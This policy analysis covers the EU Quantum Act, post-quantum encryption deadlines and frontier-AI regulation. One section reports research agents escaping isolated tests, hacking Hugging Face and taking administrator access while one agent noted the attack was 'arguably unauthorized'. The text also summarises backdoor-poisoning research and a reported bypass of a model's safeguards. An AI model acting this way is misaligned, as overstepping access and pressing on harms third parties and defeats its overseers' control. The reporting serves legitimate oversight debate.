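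Ownership of quantum companies can change quickly. In 2025 the American company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics, a British maker of trapped-ion computers, for about $1.1 billion, and took control of ID Quantique, a Swiss pioneer of quantum communication. The British government reviewed the Oxford Ionics deal under its national security law and cleared it. Neither company was in the EU, but EU firms could be bought in the same way. In its call for evidence on the Quantum Act, reproduced in VLEVA's *Verzoek om input EU kwantumverordening*, the Commission complained that member states screen foreign investment and control exports unevenly. It expected a revised EU law on investment screening, then still a proposal, to make every state check quantum deals.

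### Where the money is

Europe lacks private capital more than public money. European governments have announced €8.6 billion for quantum technologies and the United States €5.3 billion, but in 2025 American start-ups raised about €7 billion from private investors and EU start-ups €1.1 billion. These figures come from the Commission's proposal, as cited in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026). The public totals depend on what officials count. Anews reports that the EU's 2025 quantum strategy included a total of more than €11 billion from the EU and its member states.

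The strategy also put European companies' share of private quantum investment at about 5 percent and American companies' share at more than 50 percent, a ratio of about ten to one. The amounts raised in 2025 imply a ratio of about six to one, so either Europe has caught up a little or the two counts cover different companies.

Comparisons with China are much less reliable. The consultancy McKinsey has estimated China's announced public funding at about $15 billion, but Beijing publishes no single quantum budget to check this against. In March 2025 Chinese officials also announced a state-backed venture fund that they expect to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but quantum is only one of its fields.

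Europe's funding gap is widest when a company has a working product and needs a factory. According to European Law Blog (2026), this leaves promising firms open to foreign buyers or tempted to move abroad. This is the best reason to act before the technology matures. If a government waits for proof that quantum computers are useful, foreign investors may already own the companies that make them.

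### What the Quantum Act would do

The European Commission proposed the Quantum Act on 25 November 2026. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and the EU institutions aim to reach a deal in the third quarter of 2027. The Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* describes three pillars: research excellence, bringing quantum technology into use, and keeping systems and supplies secure.

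Under the research pillar, a network of institutes would share laboratories across borders, and companies and scientists would use quantum computers through a common platform. EuroHPC, which runs the EU's public supercomputers, would do most of this work. Its mandate already covers quantum computing, communication and sensing, after legislators widened it in 2026. The European Quantum Industry Consortium, a trade group, wanted a separate body for quantum, but European Law Blog argues that a second body would overlap with EuroHPC. HeadTopics' *EU-Kommission will Quantenindustrie pushen und Krypto-Umstieg erzwingen* notes that quantum chips would stay with the EU's chip partnership, so a company designing a whole machine might still have to deal with both the partnership and EuroHPC.

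The second pillar is mostly help for young companies. Every member state would have at least one centre where a start-up could find test equipment, engineers or a first public customer, though states could share one. Market-ready projects could get the label "strategic project", which would give them easier access to EU money but not exempt them from the EU's limits on state subsidies. The European Court of Auditors has found that a similar label for raw-materials projects doesn't guarantee success, and the chip "design centres of excellence" gained nothing from theirs.

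Under the third pillar, the Commission and member states would jointly monitor supply chains, identify critical suppliers and components, and try to reduce the risks they find. The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* adds that a Quantum Strategy Board of the Commission and member states would coordinate their programmes. Officials will have to question companies directly, because trade statistics describe quantum parts as poorly as they describe advanced chips. Since rival designs still need different inputs and nobody knows which shortage will matter, mapping supply chains is worth doing now, but ordering anyone to diversify would be premature.

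The act has no budget of its own. Money for research and companies would have to come from the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which the institutions have yet to settle. The act would also let the Commission set up a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy shares in companies alongside member states, the European Investment Bank and private investors. According to Hancock (2026), *EU legt Plan zur Förderung von Quantentechnologie vor*, Virkkunen told reporters the aim was €50 billion. The figure isn't in the proposal, which also doesn't specify who would pay, as Libnanews' *Quantum* points out.

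Quantum companies would have to share the fund with AI, chips, biotechnology and cybersecurity. If they got a fifth of €50 billion over seven years, they would receive about €1.4 billion a year, slightly more than EU quantum start-ups raised privately in 2025. That would roughly double their funding but still leave them far behind American companies. Unlike a laboratory grant, a fund that buys shares can also keep a company from selling itself for lack of cash.

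### Who could sell to the state

The procurement rule is the most contentious part of the act. Public bodies could buy quantum technology only from EU-controlled companies, or from partners that the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries. Stanciuc reports that the rule also covers subcontractors and that the Commission could reserve some critical parts for EU-controlled suppliers. Officials would look at who has decisive influence over a company, not where it has its offices, so the European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups would not count as EU-controlled. Libnanews describes the rule as covering "certain" public contracts, and the text doesn't require every part to come from Europe.

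The rule could have blocked a recent purchase. In October 2025 the Basque government in Spain inaugurated an IBM quantum computer in San Sebastián. Under the proposed act, a similar buyer would have to choose a European machine unless the EU approved the United States as a partner.

This is stricter than the EU's proposed rules for cloud services, which would leave most public workloads open to American companies. It seems odd to apply the stricter rule to a technology that hospitals and ministries don't yet depend on. The best defence is that exclusion is least disruptive at this stage, because few public bodies would have to abandon a system they already use. Publicly funded laboratories are also among the main buyers of quantum computers, so their orders could decide which companies survive. Europe missed that opportunity in cloud computing, and its providers lost ground to American companies.

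If a law required public buyers to choose European suppliers, researchers might have to work on a weaker machine. They would also lose the chance to compare designs, which is much of the reason for buying an early quantum computer. EuroHPC has already bought machines from European makers such as the Finnish company IQM and the French company Pasqal without such a law, which suggests that public buyers can support local firms by choice.

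The control test could also make it harder for European companies to raise the capital they lack. IQM raised $320 million in September 2025 in a round led by an American investment firm, whose minority stake doesn't give it control. But a founder who needs much more might have to choose between accepting an American investor who wants control and keeping the right to sell to European governments. Unless the equity fund offers an alternative, the rule could push a company to leave Europe.

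### Should the law wait?

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that both sides of the quantum dispute can cite. While a technology is young, nobody knows enough to regulate it well, and by the time its effects are clear, it is too entrenched to change easily.

DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group for technology companies, has asked the EU not to write quantum-specific regulation until the technology's uses are clearer. BDI, the federation of German industry, wants no added bureaucracy. The EU AI Act is a good precedent for their case. The Commission's original draft, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared the following year. An early quantum law could be just as wrong about how the technology will be used.

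In July, France and Germany called on the EU to adopt a coordinated industrial strategy and warned that Europe risked losing its edge (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU Quantum Act needs procurement, funding, governance focus, say France and Germany*). HeadTopics carries a statement, apparently from the German digital association Bitkom, welcoming the act but asking for firm funding, workable encryption standards and more public procurement, and warning against shutting out international partners.

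The comparison with the AI Act is weaker than it looks, because most of the Quantum Act coordinates public programmes and offers support that companies can ignore, rather than regulating what quantum technologies may do. An unused test centre wastes money but doesn't force any company to redesign a product. DIGITALEUROPE's objection applies mainly to the ownership rule, which would sort companies into insiders and outsiders before anyone knows whose technology works. Legislators could limit that rule to military and security uses at first, and give it an expiry date so that they have to justify renewing it.

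### A limit in the EU treaties

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and each law has to name the treaty articles it is based on. According to the European Parliament's *Quantum Act* page, the Commission planned to base the act on Articles 173, 180 and 184. Article 173 lets the EU support industry, but its third paragraph rules out harmonisation, meaning EU rules that align or replace national ones. The other two articles concern research programmes.

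A European Law Blog post published shortly before the proposal argued that these articles suit the parts of the act that coordinate research and name strategic projects, but that common duties to monitor supply chains might go further than Article 173 allows. It therefore recommended adding Article 114, which permits harmonisation to make the single market work. The 2023 Chips Act used both Article 173 and Article 114.

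The procurement rule is a harder case than supply-chain monitoring, because telling every ministry and city whom it may buy from is hard to describe as support for national policy. The Commission did not name the treaty articles behind the final text in its announcement of 25 November. If it kept the legal basis it originally planned, a member state that wanted to buy American machines could ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the rule.

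Adding Article 114 would help, but it also has limits. In 2000 the Court annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of the ban did nothing to remove obstacles to trade. A rule that shuts suppliers out could be challenged on the same ground. The Commission could answer that one EU rule on quantum suppliers is better than 27 national restrictions, which would split the market. That argument would be stronger if many member states already had such restrictions.

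### What the United States does

American law on quantum technologies mainly funds research and protects security secrets. The National Quantum Initiative Act of December 2018 authorised about $1.2 billion over five years. Its main authorisations expired in September 2023, but research continued on annual budgets. Senators proposed a renewal in December 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended, and another in January 2026.

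President Trump, meanwhile, signed two executive orders on 22 June 2026, one on encryption and one, Executive Order 14413, on quantum innovation, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). Under the innovation order, agencies will explore prizes for American-made components and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product if a company manages to make it. Quantum Computing Report adds that the order provides for special pay rates to recruit quantum specialists, a network of training institutes, and a larger FBI-led team to protect laboratories from foreign spies.

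When a government promises to buy a technology once it works, it rewards whoever solves the problem and spends little if nobody does. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, is doing something similar by testing whether any company's design could lead by 2033 to a quantum computer worth more than it costs to run. A company's funding grows as it passes each stage. This approach suits an uncertain technology better than choosing favoured companies in advance, but it favours those that already have enough capital to reach the first milestone, which many European companies lack.

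The US government has also considered taking stakes in quantum companies, as it has in Intel. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave were discussing giving the Commerce Department shares in return for funding. The department denied that it was negotiating stakes at the time. Owning shares would create the same conflict of interest as at Intel, since the government also buys computers from these companies' rivals.

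The United States legislated early and in detail on quantum exports. Since September 2024 companies have needed a licence to export advanced quantum computers, with thresholds that combine the number of qubits and the error rate, starting at 34 very accurate qubits. The rules also cover certain ultra-cold refrigerators and electronics, with exceptions for countries that have similar controls. Since January 2025 another rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese quantum computing. The EU added quantum computers and cooling equipment to its own export-control list in November 2025. These rules are binding even though the technology's uses haven't settled, and officials can revise the thresholds without a new statute. But the rules also slow scientific exchange and may push China to build its own refrigerators, as restrictions on chips have pushed it to build its own chipmaking tools.

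### Why encryption can't wait

Post-quantum cryptography belongs to a different debate, because it is meant to protect banks, hospitals and power grids that already exist. Most secure connections begin with public-key encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer would break the common methods, RSA and elliptic curves.

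Nobody has a quantum computer that can break the encryption in common use. In May 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that one with fewer than a million physical qubits could break a standard 2,048-bit RSA key in under a week. In 2019 he had estimated 20 million. The new design uses about 1,400 logical qubits. The Commission's target for 2035 is thousands of logical qubits, so if European engineers succeed, they may build the kind of machine the act is supposed to protect against. Having enough qubits isn't sufficient, though, because they also have to run billions of operations without an error.

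The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must be kept, *y* the years it takes to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will be exposed.

Suppose a hospital must keep records private for 25 years, needs 7 years to change its systems, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 15. The first two periods add up to 32 years, well above 15. A record sent just before the change is finished could become readable 8 years later, when it should stay secret for another 17. A payroll file that matters for only 3 years is safe, because 3 + 7 = 10, which is less than 15. The calculation assumes that someone is copying the records today, and intelligence agencies have good reason to. CBS News'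 *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten* quotes the NSA's claim that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information".

Organisations have a little more time to replace digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message or a piece of software, because a quantum computer could forge new ones but couldn't tamper with a conversation that is over. The exception is equipment with signature keys built into the hardware. A controller that a power company installs in 2027 may still be running in 2045, and it may be impossible to update.

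### The deadlines

The other June order is the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), Executive Order 14412, first posted as 14409. The Office of Management and Budget and the National Cyber Director lead the move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that federal agencies must protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and complete the move by 2035. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* instead reports that the order moved the final federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, perhaps mistaking the first of these dates for the last.

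From 1 January 2027, the US government must buy quantum-resistant equipment for national security systems under the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish migrating to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035. Under a non-binding EU roadmap from June 2025, member states should start by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030.

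The Quantum Act would add the first binding EU purchasing rule devoted to post-quantum protection. InfoCom reports that public administrations under the NIS2 directive would have to include this protection in certain digital purchases, starting with procedures that begin six months after the act takes effect. The duty would depend on how critical the system is, how sensitive the data are and what the change would cost. A buyer that found no suitable product would have to write a migration plan, and nobody would have to replace existing equipment wholesale. El Español describes a wider rule for purchases in the sectors NIS2 covers, which could include those by publicly owned hospitals or utilities.

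Even if Parliament and the member states agree on time in 2027, the rule could hardly apply before 2028. Until then, an EU hospital could legally buy a system with only the old encryption and run it for 15 years. This delay is a drawback of putting encryption in the same law as a disputed ownership rule. Legislators could pass the encryption part separately, since it faces little opposition. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) itself asked for concrete targets, deadlines and funding for the switch to new encryption.

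### The warnings of December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results that its unreleased models had found about lattices, the structures on which the two main American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that would solve some of the underlying problems faster than known methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. In its announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, the more regular and efficient kind used in both standards. Three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

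Two days later the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name the encryption or the companies, and Matishak and Martin found it unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's work. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up. It wants them to list everywhere they use public-key encryption, start with hardware that is hard to update, and isolate and monitor whatever they can't fix immediately.

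Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government the same day. Their two-sentence statement, published by OpenAI as *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, urges organisations to adopt the existing American standards as soon as possible. It includes no evidence or dated commitments. Several of the companies sell cloud and security services that customers would buy to make the change, but people with less to gain give the same advice.

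The vagueness caused confusion. Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks told Infosecurity Magazine that he thought a rumour that AI had cracked RSA had prompted the NSA's advice (*NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts had found no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

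Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, rejects the idea that it is safer to wait for better standards, though someone could reasonably draw that conclusion from Anthropic's paper. He argues that a company that waits would stay on RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommends hybrid schemes, which combine several methods so that an attacker has to break all of them.

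If a law names one algorithm and researchers find a flaw in it, every hospital and power company could be left with that flaw. The NSA asks buyers for "agility", meaning equipment with enough memory and processing power to run a different algorithm later. Legislators could require the same and leave the list of approved methods to a standards body, as Congress did with the technical rules for the electric grid.

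## Would infrastructure status make frontier AI safer?

Infrastructure rules would make frontier AI harder to steal, sabotage or knock offline. They would do much less about a model that helps someone build a weapon, or agents that act against their instructions, because the service keeps working in both cases. An American designation would add few duties by itself, so its effect on safety would depend mostly on whether legislators attached binding rules to it, like those that cloud companies face in Europe.

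### What infrastructure rules could prevent

These rules would do most for safety by preventing theft of a model's weights. Limits on who can open the files make them harder to reach, and alarms on unusually large transfers can interrupt a thief who is copying them. Theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one because many safeguards are separate from the weights. Developers filter requests and close abusers' accounts, but someone who runs a stolen copy on their own computers avoids both measures.

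Tampering with training data is harder to stop. Security rules can make a developer record where its data came from and check that nobody has altered the files since. Those checks miss anything an attacker planted on a public website before the developer collected it. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and even the largest model was far smaller than a frontier model. Finding a trigger like this requires testing the finished model, which infrastructure inspectors don't normally do.

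Guards, spare transformers and a second site make it less likely that sabotage of a data centre will stop a service, and rehearsed backup plans shorten the outage if it does. Incident reporting needs a deadline backed by a fine, because a company that has just had a break-in has commercial reasons to keep quiet. An authority that receives the report early can warn other targets.

None of these steps changes what a model will do for a customer, including one who wants help making a weapon. Infrastructure rules reduce that risk only indirectly, by keeping the model's weights away from people who would remove its safeguards. Network security can limit which systems an AI agent reaches, but it doesn't change the training that led the agent to try to reach them.

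### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026) involved both a security failure and a failure in the behaviour of the AI model that drove it. The model was for internal research only, and OpenAI was testing its hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or the availability of its products.

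Suppose that duties like those in NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, had covered both companies at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Duty under NIS2-style rules |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet from tests meant to be isolated | OpenAI must manage risks to its networks, including internal ones |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service; the security team repaired it and tests resumed | OpenAI must handle the incident, but probably needn't report it, because no customer lost service |
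| 11–16 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | Hugging Face must warn the authorities within a day of noticing and send fuller reports later |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to agents with administrator access to one of its research clusters | OpenAI may have to report, if access by its own agents counts as malicious |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, told the company and went public | No clear duty on OpenAI to report harm its software did elsewhere |

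The duty that applied earliest would have been the most useful. An inspector who learned in June that supposedly isolated test computers could reach the internet could have demanded a repair, and keeping test machines apart from everything else is ordinary network security. This is good evidence that infrastructure rules would have helped, but it has limits. OpenAI's security team closed some weaknesses in early July, yet the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The team didn't know how significant the May observations were, so a duty to find an incident's root cause might have done more than a general duty to manage risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

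Faster reporting might have achieved little. Hugging Face announced the attack publicly on 16 July, and activity inside OpenAI's own systems set off its alert three days later. A regulator holding Hugging Face's technical evidence could have asked every developer to check its records, which might have saved a few days, but most of the damage was already done.

No infrastructure duty addresses why the agents behaved as they did. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Earlier training had also rewarded some kinds of cheating. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its recorded reasoning, yet the intrusion continued. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded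 that alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend) had failed as much as security had.

### Rules aimed at the model

Several governments have rules or agreements that deal with the model itself. They differ most in who does the checking.

| Rule and status | What developers do | Who checks | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The European Commission's AI Office | Not beforehand, but the Commission can seek withdrawal or recall |
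| US executive order of 2 June 2026, voluntary | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | The NSA and other agencies | No |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026, voluntary | Keep internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company engages | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report critical incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports and its attorney general can sue | No |
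| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incidents reported within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |

The EU AI Act imposes the widest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets that threshold. It must then test the model, including by simulated attack, and reduce the risks it finds. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

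It is uncertain whether a court would apply the EU duties to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI has signed a voluntary code that helps developers comply, and the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the act mostly applies to models on the EU market and excludes research before a release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that attacked Hugging Face. However, one of the act's recitals, which guide interpretation but don't bind, says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

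The American order of June depends even more clearly on a release. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are "covered" based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Early access is tied to a planned release, and *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of early access. The final order also bars officials from treating it as authority for mandatory licensing. A model that a developer keeps for itself never goes through this check, and a model that is dangerous because of its knowledge of biology wouldn't be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

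Voluntary access could still be useful, because government testers have classified information about how foreign states attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems targets.

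The White House accord is the only one of these that addresses the July intrusion directly. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies are expected to ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, and to monitor them during training as well as after release, so the accord covers internal models. But it names no common auditor or testing method. The signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, are to work out the standards among themselves.

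The reviews of the Hugging Face incident show why the choice of auditor matters. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first signs dated from May, and OpenAI's own report covers that earlier period, so the company wasn't hiding it. The outside review was detailed, but OpenAI set its limits. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that stronger models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

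State law is weaker on audits than its supporters would like. California requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. Its incident rules fit the Hugging Face case poorly, since they count loss of control of a model only when it causes death or bodily injury. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law treats California's act, New York's and Illinois's SB 315 as an emerging consensus, and proposes that Congress require a yearly independent third-party audit. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that such an audit would check whether a company follows its own framework. It would miss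 a danger that the framework leaves out.

Federal proposals go further, but none was law by 4 December 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block releases, and override state AI laws. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. The assessment before internal use would have applied to OpenAI's research model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the legislation would also let the government block unsafe models. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

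### The limits of the American testing centre

A power to block releases is only as good as the tests it relies on. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates frontier models for the federal government. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

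The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. Either could happen, but outsiders cannot tell while the results remain unpublished.

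Even a well-funded centre would find it hard to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely they act in the real world. Older tests check the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake made along the way. In the Hugging Face case, a tester who checked only whether the agents had found the answers to their tasks would have missed the break-in.

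These limits would affect how a mandatory test works. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the centre would evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind only as far as the centre could keep up, as Khan points out. Anthropic's June proposal, modelled on aviation safety, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails. Under that system, an understaffed centre would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that government testing might be quicker and more independent than building a market of private assessors. But $10 million comes to $2 million per company, and each may release several models a year.

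### Keeping a service running and switching it off

The conflict between continuity and shutdown came closest to a real test on 12 June 2026, when the export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round the safeguards of one model, Fable 5. It replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company supports a power to block unsafe deployments, but wants it exercised under a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

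Export law is a poor tool for making frontier AI safer because it depends on the user's nationality. If a model is dangerous because it helps people hack, an American criminal can misuse it as easily as a foreign one.

Suppose officials sent such a letter about a model that 320 hospitals use for discharge notes or, worse, for monitoring their networks. The continuity regulator would want the service kept running, and the safety regulator would want it shut off that evening. The conflict is smaller if only one model is dangerous. Anthropic's other models kept working on 12 June, so a hospital that had tested one of them could have switched. The conflict is larger if the problem affects everything a developer runs, as it might if an attacker had broken into its systems.

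Preparing for outages can also make a shutdown harder. Keeping a copy of the model with a second company protects hospitals if the developer fails, but a safety regulator then has two copies to switch off, and thieves have two places to steal from. The copy also has any fault that is in the model itself. A better backup is an older or weaker model that a safety regulator would have little reason to stop.

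Infrastructure operators already know how to cut service to prevent a larger failure. In February 2021 the Texas grid operator ordered power cuts because the whole grid was minutes from collapse. Grid operators plan such cuts and try to spare hospitals. Officials could plan an AI shutdown the same way, choosing in advance which uses stop first and which get time to move to a backup. British ministers' objection to switching AI off altogether is a reason to plan a partial shutdown instead.

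Members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The bill was in committee in late November.

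The slowdown option is useful because officials could limit what a model does without cutting off every user. But the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. The attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and spread through several of its systems in about two days.

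### Do the two kinds of rule help each other?

The case for combining infrastructure rules with model safety rules is that each covers a weakness in the other. Blocking the release of a dangerous model achieves little if someone has already stolen it, so model rules need good security. A safety regulator also needs records of which hospitals and banks rely on a model, so that it can warn them before switching the model off. The EU AI Act already combines the two approaches by requiring developers of the riskiest models to test them and to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

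Critics of infrastructure status can argue that it would crowd out rules on the models themselves. Inspectors tend to check what they understand, which for an infrastructure agency means locks, backups and response times. An agency whose success depends on uninterrupted service will also hesitate to order a shutdown. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from making AI systems follow human values, under President Biden's 2023 order, to protecting them from outside threats, under the June order. That shift is the best evidence that attention to security can displace safety, but designation can't have caused it because AI hadn't been designated as infrastructure.

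The risk of crowding out is greater if a new federal law overrides state laws before anything replaces them. Khan warns that OpenAI's blueprint carries this risk, because Congress can override the states at once, while methods for testing loss of control may take years to develop. An infrastructure law could create the same gap if it overrode California's act and replaced it with only security and reporting duties. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding obligations on audits and incident reporting as introduced, but a summary released by one of its sponsors on 19 November describes it as keeping state laws that protect people better.

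*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and that some of their incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because they want to protect their jurisdictions. Without such a panel, infrastructure security and model testing could end up in separate bills. The security bill would be easier to pass because companies already want to protect their model weights. If it passed alone, developers would have to guard their models well but could still decide whether to release them.

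## What power would it give to governments and to AI companies?

Governments already have strong powers over technologies they consider essential to security. In 2026 the US government used or threatened to use several of these powers against the AI company Anthropic. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would add little to governments' legal powers, but it would make using them easier to justify. Strategic status could give developers cheaper loans, faster permits and fewer competitors, so critics want any support to come with obligations.

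### The powers a state can use

Governments have wanted to direct privately owned technologies before. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) compares AI with railways in wartime and steel during industrial mobilisation. President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War to head off a strike, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because Congress hadn't authorised it. A president who wants to direct an AI company therefore needs a statute, and several are available.

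| Power | Legal trigger in the United States | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | The President considers a contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | A company can refuse some orders, and Congress must renew the power every few years |
| Supplier exclusion | Someone might sabotage or manipulate a sensitive government system through a supplier's product | Written findings, notice to Congress, and the courts |
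| Investment screening | A foreign purchase could threaten national security | Fixed deadlines; courts can require a fair procedure but can't review the President's finding |
| Control of access | The Commerce Department decides that exporting an item poses a security risk | Very weak, because Congress exempted export controls from most court review |
| Ownership stakes | No general power; the company agrees, usually in return for money or an approval | The company's consent and Congress's control of spending |

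The broadest of these laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the President issue priority orders, which a company must accept and fill before its other orders. If the Pentagon placed such an order for a developer's computing capacity, hospitals using the same computers might have to wait. They couldn't recover damages, because the act protects a company that breaks other contracts to comply. The act's definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. The act has its own definition of critical infrastructure, so adding AI to the list of sectors wouldn't settle whether AI qualifies, but government lawyers could cite the listing to support an order.

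President Biden used the Defense Production Act on AI in October 2023, but only to collect information. His executive order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report their plans, security measures and test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Investment screening also depends little on designation. The US Treasury's rules list the kinds of infrastructure in which a small foreign stake can be reviewed, and officials would have to amend that list separately. Britain's National Security and Investment Act already names AI, computing hardware and quantum technologies among 17 sensitive sectors. A buyer needs clearance before taking more than a quarter of a company in one of them, whether or not ministers regard it as critical infrastructure.

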